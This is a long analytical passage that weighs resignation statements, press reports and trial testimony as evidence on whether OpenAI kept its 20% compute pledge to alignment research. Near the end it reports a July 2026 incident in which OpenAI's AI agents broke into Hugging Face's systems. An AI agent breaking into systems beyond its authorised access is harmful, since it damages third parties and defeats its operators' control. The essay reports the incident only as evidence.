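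Suppose that one year in five brings an upheaval that raises everybody's chance of a critical exit to 8%, whether or not the company has broken its pledge. The chance of five or more exits in such a year is 91%. Without a breach, the overall chance of five or more is then four fifths of 5% plus one fifth of 91%, or 22%. With a breach, it is 63%. The ratio of the second chance to the first falls from 11 to just under 3, so five or more exits raise a 40% suspicion of a breach to 65% instead of 88%. An outsider who knows about the upheaval learns almost nothing from the exits about whether the company broke its pledge.

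The complaints also have to be about the same thing. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in August 2024, during the run of safety departures, and criticised the company publicly that October. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) explains that he accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law when it trained its models and argued that chatbots did society more harm than good. Counting him among the critical departures would not make it any more likely that OpenAI withheld compute from alignment research.

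### Kokotajlo's count of August 2024

Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI is the best-known figure of this kind. It implies that about 14 people left, nearly half the group, mostly within 2024. Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation. Even if each of the 30 had a one-in-five chance of leaving during the period, the chance of 14 or more departures would be less than one in a thousand. It is difficult to find out what did make them leave.

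Kokotajlo counted departures, not complaints, so the rates in the table above don't apply to his figure. Goldman lists eight people who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, but being on the list doesn't show that a person alleged anything. Sutskever praised OpenAI when he left. Kokotajlo's count is also approximate, and he had left the company four months earlier. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and Goldman doesn't report whether Kokotajlo counted them among the 16.

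He told Goldman that the exits had "not been like a coordinated thing" and that people were individually giving up. If he is right, nobody organised a walkout, but the exits could still be far from independent, because people who never discuss their plans can all react to the same event. These 30 people had several such events. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, and three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Six months later the Superalignment team lost both its leaders and was gone within days. A refusal of compute could have driven people out, but so could any of these events, even if the company was giving them all the compute it had promised.

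Kokotajlo couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Miles Brundage published much the same judgement two months later. Kokotajlo said he had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis, which "sort of sealed the deal".

Kokotajlo's complaint in the interview is about a plan that colleagues shared, not a public commitment, though it sounds like an allegation of a broken promise. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian bill on powerful AI models, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". The plan had been to study the long-term risks, get voluntary commitments from companies about what they would do if their models became dangerous, and use the results as a template for laws. OpenAI may have abandoned that plan, and people who joined because of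 it had reason to feel let down.

The departures should raise a reader's suspicion about the 20% pledge a little, because a team that can't get promised resources will probably lose people faster than one that can. A likelihood ratio of 2 would be easy to defend, but 11 would be hard to defend because it assumes that about 14 people who lived through the same upheavals each came to a separate conclusion about compute.

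### Grievances, rivals and money

A motive alone isn't enough to discredit a resignation statement, though people who want to dismiss one often point to the speaker's motives. Nearly everyone who resigns publicly has some motive. Whether it discredits the statement depends on what it would lead a person to write if the company had done nothing wrong.

Leike had lost a long argument with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. People who lose such arguments often come to see the winners as irresponsible, not just mistaken, which is a reason for caution about his verdict on the company's culture. But he would also have lost an argument, and been just as aggrieved, if OpenAI had refused his team compute that it had promised. His grievance is about what we would expect whether or not OpenAI broke that promise, so readers can't use it to judge which happened.

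Meyer offers a less flattering explanation for Brundage's exit. OpenAI had narrowed his job over the years and given parts of his field to newer and more senior hires, which people in Silicon Valley call "getting layered". Meyer suggests that losing the economics team to the new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. Meyer makes clear that this is a guess, and Brundage did not immediately respond to him. If it is right, readers should be more sceptical about the reasons Brundage gave for leaving. It would barely affect his claim that no lab was ready for AGI, because he said the same of companies that had not reduced his role.

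Dismissal gives people a stronger grievance, and the facts are often in dispute. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was one person with knowledge of the situation, and they could not say what the two had allegedly leaked. They also reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

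Aschenbrenner later gave his own account on a podcast. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had received a formal warning after taking his worries about OpenAI's security to the board. He had also shared a document about preparing for AGI with three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he said, according to NDTV. He denied that the document was sensitive and said OpenAI had told him explicitly that his security memo was a major reason for the dismissal.

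In both accounts, Aschenbrenner gave a document to people outside OpenAI. They differ over whether it contained anything sensitive and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never written to the board. An outsider might settle the first question by reading the document, but only the people who decided to fire him know the answer to the second. Neither question is about the 20% pledge. If Aschenbrenner is right on both, OpenAI punished a researcher for warning its board. That would be serious, but it would not show how much compute his team received.

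Some researchers who resign go to competitors. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which benefits when safety researchers think badly of OpenAI. But a researcher who really couldn't get enough compute for alignment work would also look for an employer who offered more, and only a few companies could. The move therefore doesn't help readers tell an honest complaint from a self-serving one.

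Researchers who leave to start a company have mixed incentives. They may want investors and recruits to believe that the old company had gone wrong, or they may prefer not to antagonize powerful former colleagues. Sutskever founded his own AI company after leaving, so readers who discount Leike's criticism because he went to a rival have similar reason to discount the praise in Sutskever's farewell.

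Giving up money is evidence that a speaker is sincere, but people tend to treat it as proof that the speaker is right. Coxon told Axios that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, if anything more harshly. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, as Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity was. It doesn't prove his claims, because people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, and leaving early gave him only four months to see how Anthropic behaved.

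A motive should lower a reader's trust in a speaker's judgements much more than in factual claims that other people can check. Suppose a resentful former employee writes that safety has taken a back seat. Resentment alone could explain why he thinks so, even if he is sincere, since people who feel wronged weigh things differently. Now suppose he writes that his team received 4% of the company's chips in March. Resentment would explain why he mentions the figure, but inventing it would be risky, because dozens of former colleagues would know and the company could embarrass him by publishing the real one.

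This protection is weak when the only people who could check a claim are the company's own executives, who may prefer to say nothing. It also doesn't stop a resentful speaker from choosing among true facts and mentioning only the one bad quarter out of four. So when such a speaker gives a figure, it is worth asking what the figures were for the periods he left out.

### Research on whistleblowers and employee reviews

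Economists have studied who exposes corporate wrongdoing, using far larger samples than are available in AI safety. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 investor lawsuits filed against companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it.

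Of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Employees were therefore one of the most important sources, but others exposed most of the frauds. Dyck and colleagues observe that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so this supports the view that silence from staff is weak evidence of good conduct.

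Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became known, 82% said that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their responsibilities. Many others hid their identity (45% of the total according to the introduction of the 2009 manuscript, 37% according to a later passage). Of the cases with a known whistleblower, 29% also involved a lawsuit for wrongful dismissal. In these cases, Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had fired people for raising the alarm or whether people had raised the alarm in revenge for being fired. The same uncertainty applies to Aschenbrenner's case.

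The most useful evidence on motive comes from healthcare. Under American law, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered, and the government pays for a great deal of healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare also had a smaller share of frivolous suits, whereas one would expect a larger share if money tempted people into false accusations. A selfish reason to speak seems to have brought out more true claims without many more false ones, at least where a court would examine them. Nobody examines a thread on X in that way, so this result may not extend to resignation statements.

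Every company in the sample faced a credible allegation of fraud, so the study shows roughly how often employees speak up when something is wrong. It doesn't show how often they allege wrongdoing at innocent companies, and a likelihood ratio requires both rates. The career risks of speaking up probably differ too. A lawyer for James Bingham, a whistleblower at Xerox, said that Bingham would never work in corporate America again, whereas Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic. AI researchers may therefore criticise their employers more readily than the accountants and salespeople of the 1990s did, whether or not the company has broken a pledge.

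Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, come closer to supplying both numbers, because they compared companies that went on to break rules with similar companies that did not. They used anonymous employee reviews from Glassdoor, a website for rating employers. The sample covered more than 4,000 public companies between 2008 and 2016 and a vocabulary of over 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. Campbell and Shang identified the words that were more common before a violation, combined them into a risk index, and tested the index on cases they had not used to build it.

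The index helped to predict violations even after controlling for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It worked best over longer periods and for companies with little history of misconduct. It also rose before employees filed formal whistleblower complaints. Most of the reviews did not allege misconduct. Employees wrote about pressure, bosses and promotion, and how they wrote about these things helped to predict what the company would do later.

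A related study, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that employees' overall ratings of their company fell by 0.20 standard deviations in years when misconduct was under way but still secret. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the same state as the headquarters and those likely to be managers, all of whom presumably knew more. But the fall was small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from a year of misconduct would be lower than one from an ordinary year only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if misconduct made no difference. A difference of this size is informative when averaged over thousands of employees, but one employee's unhappiness is very weak evidence of misconduct.

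Campbell and Shang's result gives some support to people who take general complaints about culture seriously, as many did with Leike's. But it concerns violations that authorities punished at public companies, not voluntary pledges. Glassdoor also collects reviews from thousands of people with all kinds of opinions, while the public resignation statements from OpenAI and Anthropic are few and come from people who felt strongly enough to sign them. And the index predicts the risk of some future violation. By analogy, Leike's remarks about shiny products might be a reason to expect some kind of trouble at OpenAI, but not much of a reason to think it had already broken the compute pledge.

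### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon's exit in September 2026 is an unusually good test of whether people who leave hold different views from those who stay, because colleagues who had not left responded in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports two of the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior developers worry more. He said that companies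 carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg quotes a third colleague, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The replies and an open letter from July make it very unlikely that only people unhappy enough to resign think this way. Nolan writes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, while Lichtenberg puts the number at more than 1,100. The signatories called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories argued that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

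The agreement of current staff is less clearly evidence that the danger is real. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all chose to work at Anthropic, and whatever beliefs draw people there will be common among those who stay as well as those who leave. The computer scientist Newport makes a version of this point in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He suspects that an ideology in which superintelligence will either save or destroy the world has influenced the companies' leaders and many of their employees. He also thinks that the recent alarm is really about one narrow type of system, which companies run unsupervised for long periods with hacking tools, and that they could simply stop building it.

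Nolan mentions a group less exposed to this objection, the machine learning researchers who answered a 2022 AI Impacts survey, most of whom presumably never worked at Anthropic. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Some may have answered because they were already worried, though, so the survey doesn't eliminate selection entirely.

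Press summaries made the endorsements sound broader than they were. The standfirst of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Coxon resigned with that accusation and that Hubinger "replied that he is correct". Coxon had made several claims, including that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger's "correct here" referred to the claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", and Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that the risk from present models is low.

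Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agreed that people who build AI fear it could end in extinction, and the replies and the July letter support the view that competition makes the problem harder. None of them alleged that Anthropic had broken a pledge, and Amodei and Kaplan would hardly have signed a letter accusing their own company of breaking one. Each endorsement is about equally likely whether or not Anthropic broke a pledge (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so even 1,300 of them should barely change the estimate.

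Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets, Gizmodo reports, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He could have accused Anthropic of something worse, and had just given up his equity, so his answer counts in the company's favour. It counts only slightly, because someone who spends four months training models may never see whether the company follows its safety policy. The same answer from a person who had run Anthropic's safety evaluations for three years would be far better evidence.

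## Checking the statement against other sources and later events

Jan Leike was in a good position to know when he wrote that his team was sometimes struggling for compute, but he gave no figure and may not have been free to give one. Outsiders therefore need other evidence to judge whether OpenAI kept its 20% pledge. About half a dozen people spoke to Fortune in May 2024, four spoke to The New Yorker for an April 2026 article, and several former insiders testified that spring in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. However, some of the magazines' sources may be the same people, and the witnesses in court mostly talked about other things.

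### Kinds of confirmation

Five kinds of evidence can confirm what a departing employee wrote. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they are:

1. Internal records, such as budgets, usage logs and purchase orders. People write these to run the company, usually before there is any dispute to win.
2. Sworn testimony. Witnesses who knowingly lie risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can question them.
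3. Named witnesses. They stake their reputations, and readers can check what jobs they held and what they could have seen.
4. Anonymous witnesses. The reporter knows who they are, but readers can't check their jobs or allow for their grudges.
5. Later events. Usually nobody disputes that they happened, but they can have many causes.

This order has many exceptions. An anonymous engineer who managed the team's queue of experiments would know more about its compute than a named executive from the sales department. A witness under oath is less likely to lie, but she can still honestly repeat an office rumour that she believes. Records also need careful reading. A budget shows how much compute a team was supposed to get, which may be more than it used if the chips arrived late.

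The best evidence on the 20% pledge would be OpenAI's quarterly compute allocations and its total compute in July 2023, but no such record appears to be public. The New Yorker's reporters obtained many internal documents, including about seventy pages of Slack messages assembled by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the pledge, and Sutskever assembled his material before the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, four months after the pledge. The reporters relied on what people told them about the team's compute.

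### What makes two sources independent

A source is independent of another if its account doesn't derive from the other's. A practical way to check is to ask whether an error in one account would probably appear in the other.

An article based on another article is the easiest case to recognise. The New Yorker published its investigation on 6 April 2026, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised it the same day. So did the business newsletter Tech Brew, which reported that the Superalignment team got around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute "on the oldest hardware". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quoted the original passage at length and concluded that OpenAI had "massively broken" its promise. Someone who read both Tech Brew and thezvi would have seen the compute figure twice, from the same four people. Tech Brew also slightly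 overstated the claim, since the researcher who mentioned old hardware said only that most of the team's compute was on it.

Two people can also depend on one informant without knowing it. Suppose Leike had told a team meeting that they were getting 2% of the company's chips. Ten people could sincerely repeat this to reporters, and the figure would still come only from him. This could easily happen with compute, because the head of a team negotiates its allocation and most researchers only hear the result. But researchers know first-hand if their own requests for extra chips were refused, so several people describing such refusals are better evidence than several people quoting the same percentage.

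Witnesses can be independent even if they know each other and share opinions. Two members of the same team may both resent the same executive and still have seen different refusals. Their shared resentment is a reason to be careful about how they describe the company, but the refusals they saw still count as two separate observations.

### What Fortune's sources added

Four days after Leike's thread, and after the unnamed team member had spoken to TechCrunch, Kahn published the most detailed account of the allegation so far. He had about six sources who were familiar with how the Superalignment team worked. They said OpenAI's researchers could request "flex" compute beyond their quarterly budget for new projects that came up between budget meetings. According to the sources, the team's regular budget was far below 20%, and executives routinely refused its flex requests. One source said the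 shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources went much further than Leike, who had mentioned a struggle without giving its cause. They said executives had turned the team down. If the pledge meant researchers could have up to 20% on request, such refusals would break it.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five supported Leike's account and said the problems got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source said the shortages had plagued the team "from the get-go".

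The disagreement about dates makes the group a little more believable, because people who have agreed on a story, or who all heard it from one colleague, don't usually contradict each other about when things happened. But they all agreed that the team never got close to 20%. They may also all have been right about the dates, since a shortage can exist from the start and get worse later.

The dates matter more for explaining a breach than for establishing one. If the shortage began in November, it was probably because the team lost its protector after a failed coup, and OpenAI may have meant to honour the pledge when announcing it. If the team was short from the beginning, OpenAI may never have budgeted for the pledge. The dissenting source's version is therefore worse for the company, though it comes from only one person.

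Kahn writes that his sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both, so at least some of them presumably still worked at OpenAI. This partly answers the worry that outsiders hear only from people unhappy enough to resign. But OpenAI had just broken up the team, and the staff who called a reporter that week were probably among the angriest.

The sources had presumably all read Leike's thread, too. It could have influenced how they described the past year, much as witnesses to a car crash remember a higher speed after hearing someone else's estimate. It seems less likely that the thread made them remember refusals that never happened, especially since TechCrunch's source described refusals within a day of it.

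### What The New Yorker's sources added

Nearly two years later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a number. In the passage of their New Yorker article that thezvi reproduces, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at between one and two per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of it "was actually on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". (A cluster is a large group of chips that people use together as one machine.)

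Giving a number is riskier for a source than making a general complaint. This number is also more useful for judging the pledge, because what Fortune's sources said would have been true even of a team that got 5% a year, and a team that got 1 or 2% received less than that.

The four people gave a share of "the company's compute", while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. For 2% of the later total to equal 5% of the July 2023 base, OpenAI would have had to be running two and a half times as much compute as that entire base. To equal 20%, it would have had to be running ten times as much. According to Leike, the base already included everything on order, so OpenAI is unlikely to have reached even two and a half times that amount in ten months. The different base makes the figure less exact, but it almost certainly doesn't explain why the team seemed to have so little.

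The New Yorker's range of 1% to 2% doesn't rule out the reading in which OpenAI owed most of the compute in the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources, describing that timetable, gave the same numbers as an example for the early years. Perhaps the source chose them because the team was getting about that much, or perhaps the same person later spoke to Farrow and Marantz.

As for the complaint about old chips, OpenAI did not promise that the compute would be new, and the total it had secured by July 2023 naturally included old chips. But compute means processing capacity, and old chips have less of it. A team with 2,000 chips, 1,500 of which run at a third of the speed of the others, can do about as much work as a team with 1,000 fast ones. If the four people were counting chips, the team's share of OpenAI's processing capacity may have been even lower than 1 or 2%. If they were measuring capacity,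 the figure already reflects the chips' age, and a reader who also marks OpenAI down for old chips is counting their age twice.

Farrow and Marantz write that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, and add in brackets that "OpenAI disputes this." In that position, the remark most naturally refers to the researchers' belief about why they had the worse chips. It may also cover the figure of 1 to 2%, but a reader can't assume it does.

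Leike talked to The New Yorker under his own name. After describing the new team and its promised compute, the article quotes him as saying, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." That suggests he had come to see the announcement partly as a way to keep researchers from leaving. But he doesn't allege in that remark that OpenAI broke the pledge, and the article doesn't name him as the source of the percentage.

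thezvi thought the article mostly fair, though written in a style that makes things look suspicious. He also sided with Altman over Musk on the history of their quarrel, so he doesn't simply accept every charge against OpenAI. But his confidence about the compute adds nothing to the evidence, because for this allegation he was working from the same passage.

### Do the two groups overlap?

Neither magazine named its sources on the percentage, so outsiders can only estimate how likely it is that the two groups of sources overlap. Kahn reports that about 25 people remained on the team when it closed. Adding the two leaders and a few close collaborators gives roughly 30 people who might have known about the compute. If Fortune's six sources and The New Yorker's four were random picks from those 30, the chance that at least one person was in both groups would be 61%.

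People who talk to one reporter are more likely to talk to another, so the sources were not a random sample. If only 15 of the 30 were willing to speak to the press, the chance of an overlap rises to 91%. Leike might be in both groups, since he spoke to The New Yorker and a named source can also give information anonymously. TechCrunch's source might be in both as well.

So the number of insiders who have confirmed the allegation could be as low as six, rather than the eleven you get by adding one, six and four, if the later reporters spoke to people whom Kahn had already interviewed. Six people is still a large part of a small team, and the second report would have some value even if the overlap were complete. The sources would have repeated the substance of their story after two years, when they were less angry and most of them had less to fear from OpenAI, and would have added a figure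 that someone could disprove.

These reports can't replace the missing record. As far as the articles show, everyone who put a number on the allocation was on the Superalignment team or close to it. They may not have known the size of the July 2023 base or how much compute other teams spent on the same problem. An account from someone who planned compute for all of OpenAI would be more useful than another from the team, because it would cover both and come from someone without the same grievance.

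### What the trial added

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI insiders to attack Altman's credibility.

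One of the witnesses was Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called on 7 May. She had left OpenAI in late 2024 with a farewell note about being more effective elsewhere. She told the jury that while she was there, OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. She had also been concerned that the board members who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Campbell saw both periods she was comparing, but her comparisons are fairly general and could easily be made about a company that had kept all its promises.

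Campbell was more specific about an episode in India. According to NeuronFeed's report of her evidence, Microsoft made GPT-4 available there through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models ahead of release, had evaluated it. Campbell acknowledged that this model posed minimal risk, but she thought the company had to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

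The India story shows how an allegation can gain support. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo complained, apparently about the same episode, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. In 2025, an Atlantic article that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees mentioned a breach of the safety board's protocols, according to Slashdot's summary, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The New Yorker then quoted Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI when it happened, as saying that the safety review "just was kind of completely ignored". A month later, Campbell described the episode in court.

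Hilton's and Campbell's accounts are much better evidence than "some employees believed", because readers know who they are, and Campbell was under oath. The compute allegation has not been strengthened in the same way. It gained a specific figure between 2024 and 2026, but no named person has publicly vouched for the figure. The India episode, however, is a breach of an internal procedure. Showing that it also broke a pledge would require finding a public promise that the board would review every model before release.

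Unlike trial testimony, a resignation statement isn't tested by cross-examination. At trial, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". According to NeuronFeed, she also conceded that building AGI would take a great deal of money and that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. These answers help explain why OpenAI became more commercial, but they don't help show that it kept the 20% pledge, which was about how to divide the compute it already had.

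Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, gave the jury a very different view six days after Campbell. Piedmont Exedra reports that Achiam, who started at the company as an intern in 2017, said it was deeply committed to safety and praised its leaders' hard work. He also recalled telling Musk at a staff meeting in 2018 that racing to build AGI was unsafe. Musk called him a jackass, and his colleagues later gave him a trophy with a golden jackass on it for standing up to Musk over safety. When one of Musk's lawyers asked about his equity in OpenAI, Achiam admitted it was worth more than $10 million.

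Achiam's equity is a reason to discount his opinion of OpenAI somewhat, just as Campbell's disappointment over the closure of her team is a reason to discount hers. Achiam's group had closed too, which makes his loyalty more notable, although OpenAI did give him a new title. The two don't really contradict each other. A company could have many people who care about safety, as Achiam testified, and still become more focused on products, as Campbell testified. Either could be true whether the company gave the Superalignment team 20% of its compute or 2%.

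Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, could have been the most useful witness on the pledge. Kahn's sources named her among the executives involved in decisions on the team's compute, and The New Yorker reported that she had discussed the commitment with Leike. But her recorded testimony made news for other reasons. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal department had cleared a model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. She also testified that he would tell two people opposite things. Even so, she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023, according to CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

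Murati's evidence that Altman misled a colleague about a safety review is a reason to trust his unsupported assurances less, including any about compute. But it doesn't show how much compute the Superalignment team received, since he may still have kept his word about that.

Trials leave out much that a reader would want to know, because courts only hear evidence on the claims before them. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press story in Jamaica Gleaner, *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). When Musk's lead lawyer tried to bring up The New Yorker's profile while questioning Altman, she quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. That exchange therefore did not test the figure of 1 to 2%.

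News reports may also misstate testimony. Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that both her own team and the Superalignment team would close, and NeuronFeed also reports that the two teams closed together. But the Superalignment team had already closed in May, as Kahn reported at the time. Either Campbell or the reporters conflated the two closures. Both articles rely on one morning's testimony from one witness, so their agreement doesn't confirm the date. The court transcript would show what Campbell said.

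### Why the verdict settles no pledge

On 18 May the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. The nine jurors found that he had sued after the three-year legal deadline (Fortune, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury's decision was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

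Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises to him. The jury didn't have to decide whether it believed Campbell, Murati or Achiam.

The dates make the verdict even less relevant to the compute pledge. The technology site devtake gives the cut-off dates for Musk's claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. If those dates are right, the jury found that the events Musk was complaining about happened before OpenAI made the 20% pledge in July 2023. A verdict on the merits wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI kept the pledge either, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's duties as a charity and the enrichment of its insiders, and a jury could have found for him on both without considering how much computing power the Superalignment team had.

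The verdict doesn't prove that OpenAI keeps its word, nor does it establish that the three weeks of unflattering testimony about the company was true.

### A test for later events

A later event helps show that a company broke a particular pledge only if the event would have been much less likely had the company kept the pledge. People often decide that a resignation statement was right after something goes wrong, but an event that doesn't meet this test isn't evidence that the company broke the pledge, though it may be important for other reasons.

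The end of the Superalignment team in May 2024 passes this test in part. A company that had been giving the team a fifth of its 2023 compute would have had a very large research programme under way, and would probably have looked for a new head before moving some 25 people to other groups. But companies do merge even well-funded teams after both leaders leave in the same week. The resignations of Leike and Sutskever also helped to cause the closure, which was less surprising after they left than it would have been a month earlier. It therefore adds less evidence for someone who has already taken Leike's resignation into account.

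The closure is better evidence about the remaining three years of the pledge than about the ten months before it. Whether OpenAI kept the pledge in those later years depends on whether it continued the work elsewhere on a large scale. The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, meaning the prevention of disasters that could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. A company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. If OpenAI had been spending a substantial part of the promised compute on controlling superintelligence, its press office would have had good reason to know about it and publicise it. Still, this was one representative's remark, and a press officer may not recognise a research area by the name a journalist gives it.

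The test gives a different result for the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Leike had written two years earlier that OpenAI should give more attention to security and monitoring, among other things, and the intrusion is a reason to take that worry seriously. But it is very weak evidence about the chips his team received in 2023. The two are connected only if more chips would have led to better research, OpenAI would have built the results into its agents by 2026, and those agents would then have stayed out of Hugging Face. Each step is possible, but since all three are needed, the intrusion is only slightly less likely if OpenAI kept its pledge than if it broke it.

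The intrusion is also weaker evidence for Leike's broader warning than it seems. He named eight areas that needed more attention. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of producing a well-publicised failure within the next two years, the chance of at least one would be 96%, so someone waiting for an event to match his list would almost certainly have found one. The intrusion would be more useful for testing what OpenAI had promised by July 2026 about controlling its agents, since an agent that breaks into another company's systems could directly violate such a promise.

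## Reading the company's reply

OpenAI has the records that could settle whether it kept its 20% pledge, so its replies deserve as close a reading as Jan Leike's thread. Since May 2024, its executives have replied publicly to Leike and then to a group of US senators, but they have not said how much compute the promised work received.

### What the company concedes

A company usually answers a critical resignation in one or more of the ways below. The ratios are rough judgements of how much each reply should change a reader's belief about whether the company broke a particular pledge.

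| Reply | What the company concedes | Rough likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Nothing | 1 to 1.2 |
| Thanks without an answer | Nothing about the pledge | 1 to 1.3 |
| Denial of the facts | Nothing | 0.3 if specific, 0.9 if vague |
| A different reading of the pledge | Often, that it fell short on the usual reading | 1.5 to 3 on the usual reading |
| A new pledge in place of the old | That the old one no longer binds it | 1 to 2 |
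| Disclosure of records | Whatever the records show | Far below or far above 1 |

A denial is stronger evidence if somebody could disprove it, and nobody can disprove a company's statement that it takes its commitments seriously. If OpenAI had written that the Superalignment team received 21% of the July 2023 compute total in every quarter, any of about 30 people could have contradicted it, and a company that had broken its pledge would hesitate to take that risk.

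Silence, thanks and general assurances are all non-denials, meaning the company doesn't say whether the alleged facts are true. A non-denial is only weak evidence of a broken pledge, because companies ignore unfounded accusations too. Suppose 80% of companies that broke a pledge would fail to answer a reporter, as would 70% of those that kept it. Silence would then be about 1.1 times (80/70) as likely from a company that broke its pledge. If the probability of a broken pledge was 40% before the company failed to answer, it would rise to 43%.

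If a company offers a new reading of its pledge, that usually counts against it, because a company that delivered what people thought it had promised has little reason to argue that it promised something else. But sometimes people did misread the pledge. For example, OpenAI would have been right to correct the South China Morning Post's version, in which the 20% applied to everything the company would buy over four years.

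Truthful companies also have good reasons to stay silent. Lawyers often advise against commenting on anything that could end up in court. An employer that discusses why someone left may intrude on that person's privacy and look like a bully, even if it is right. Compute totals are commercially sensitive because a rival could use them to estimate how large a model the company can train next.

These are better reasons for withholding details than for refusing to answer at all. OpenAI could state what share of its July 2023 compute went to superintelligence alignment without revealing the total or discussing any employee. The reasons also become less convincing with time. A press office may miss a reporter's deadline because it is busy, but a company that still hasn't given a figure two years later has decided not to give one.

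### OpenAI's replies in May 2024

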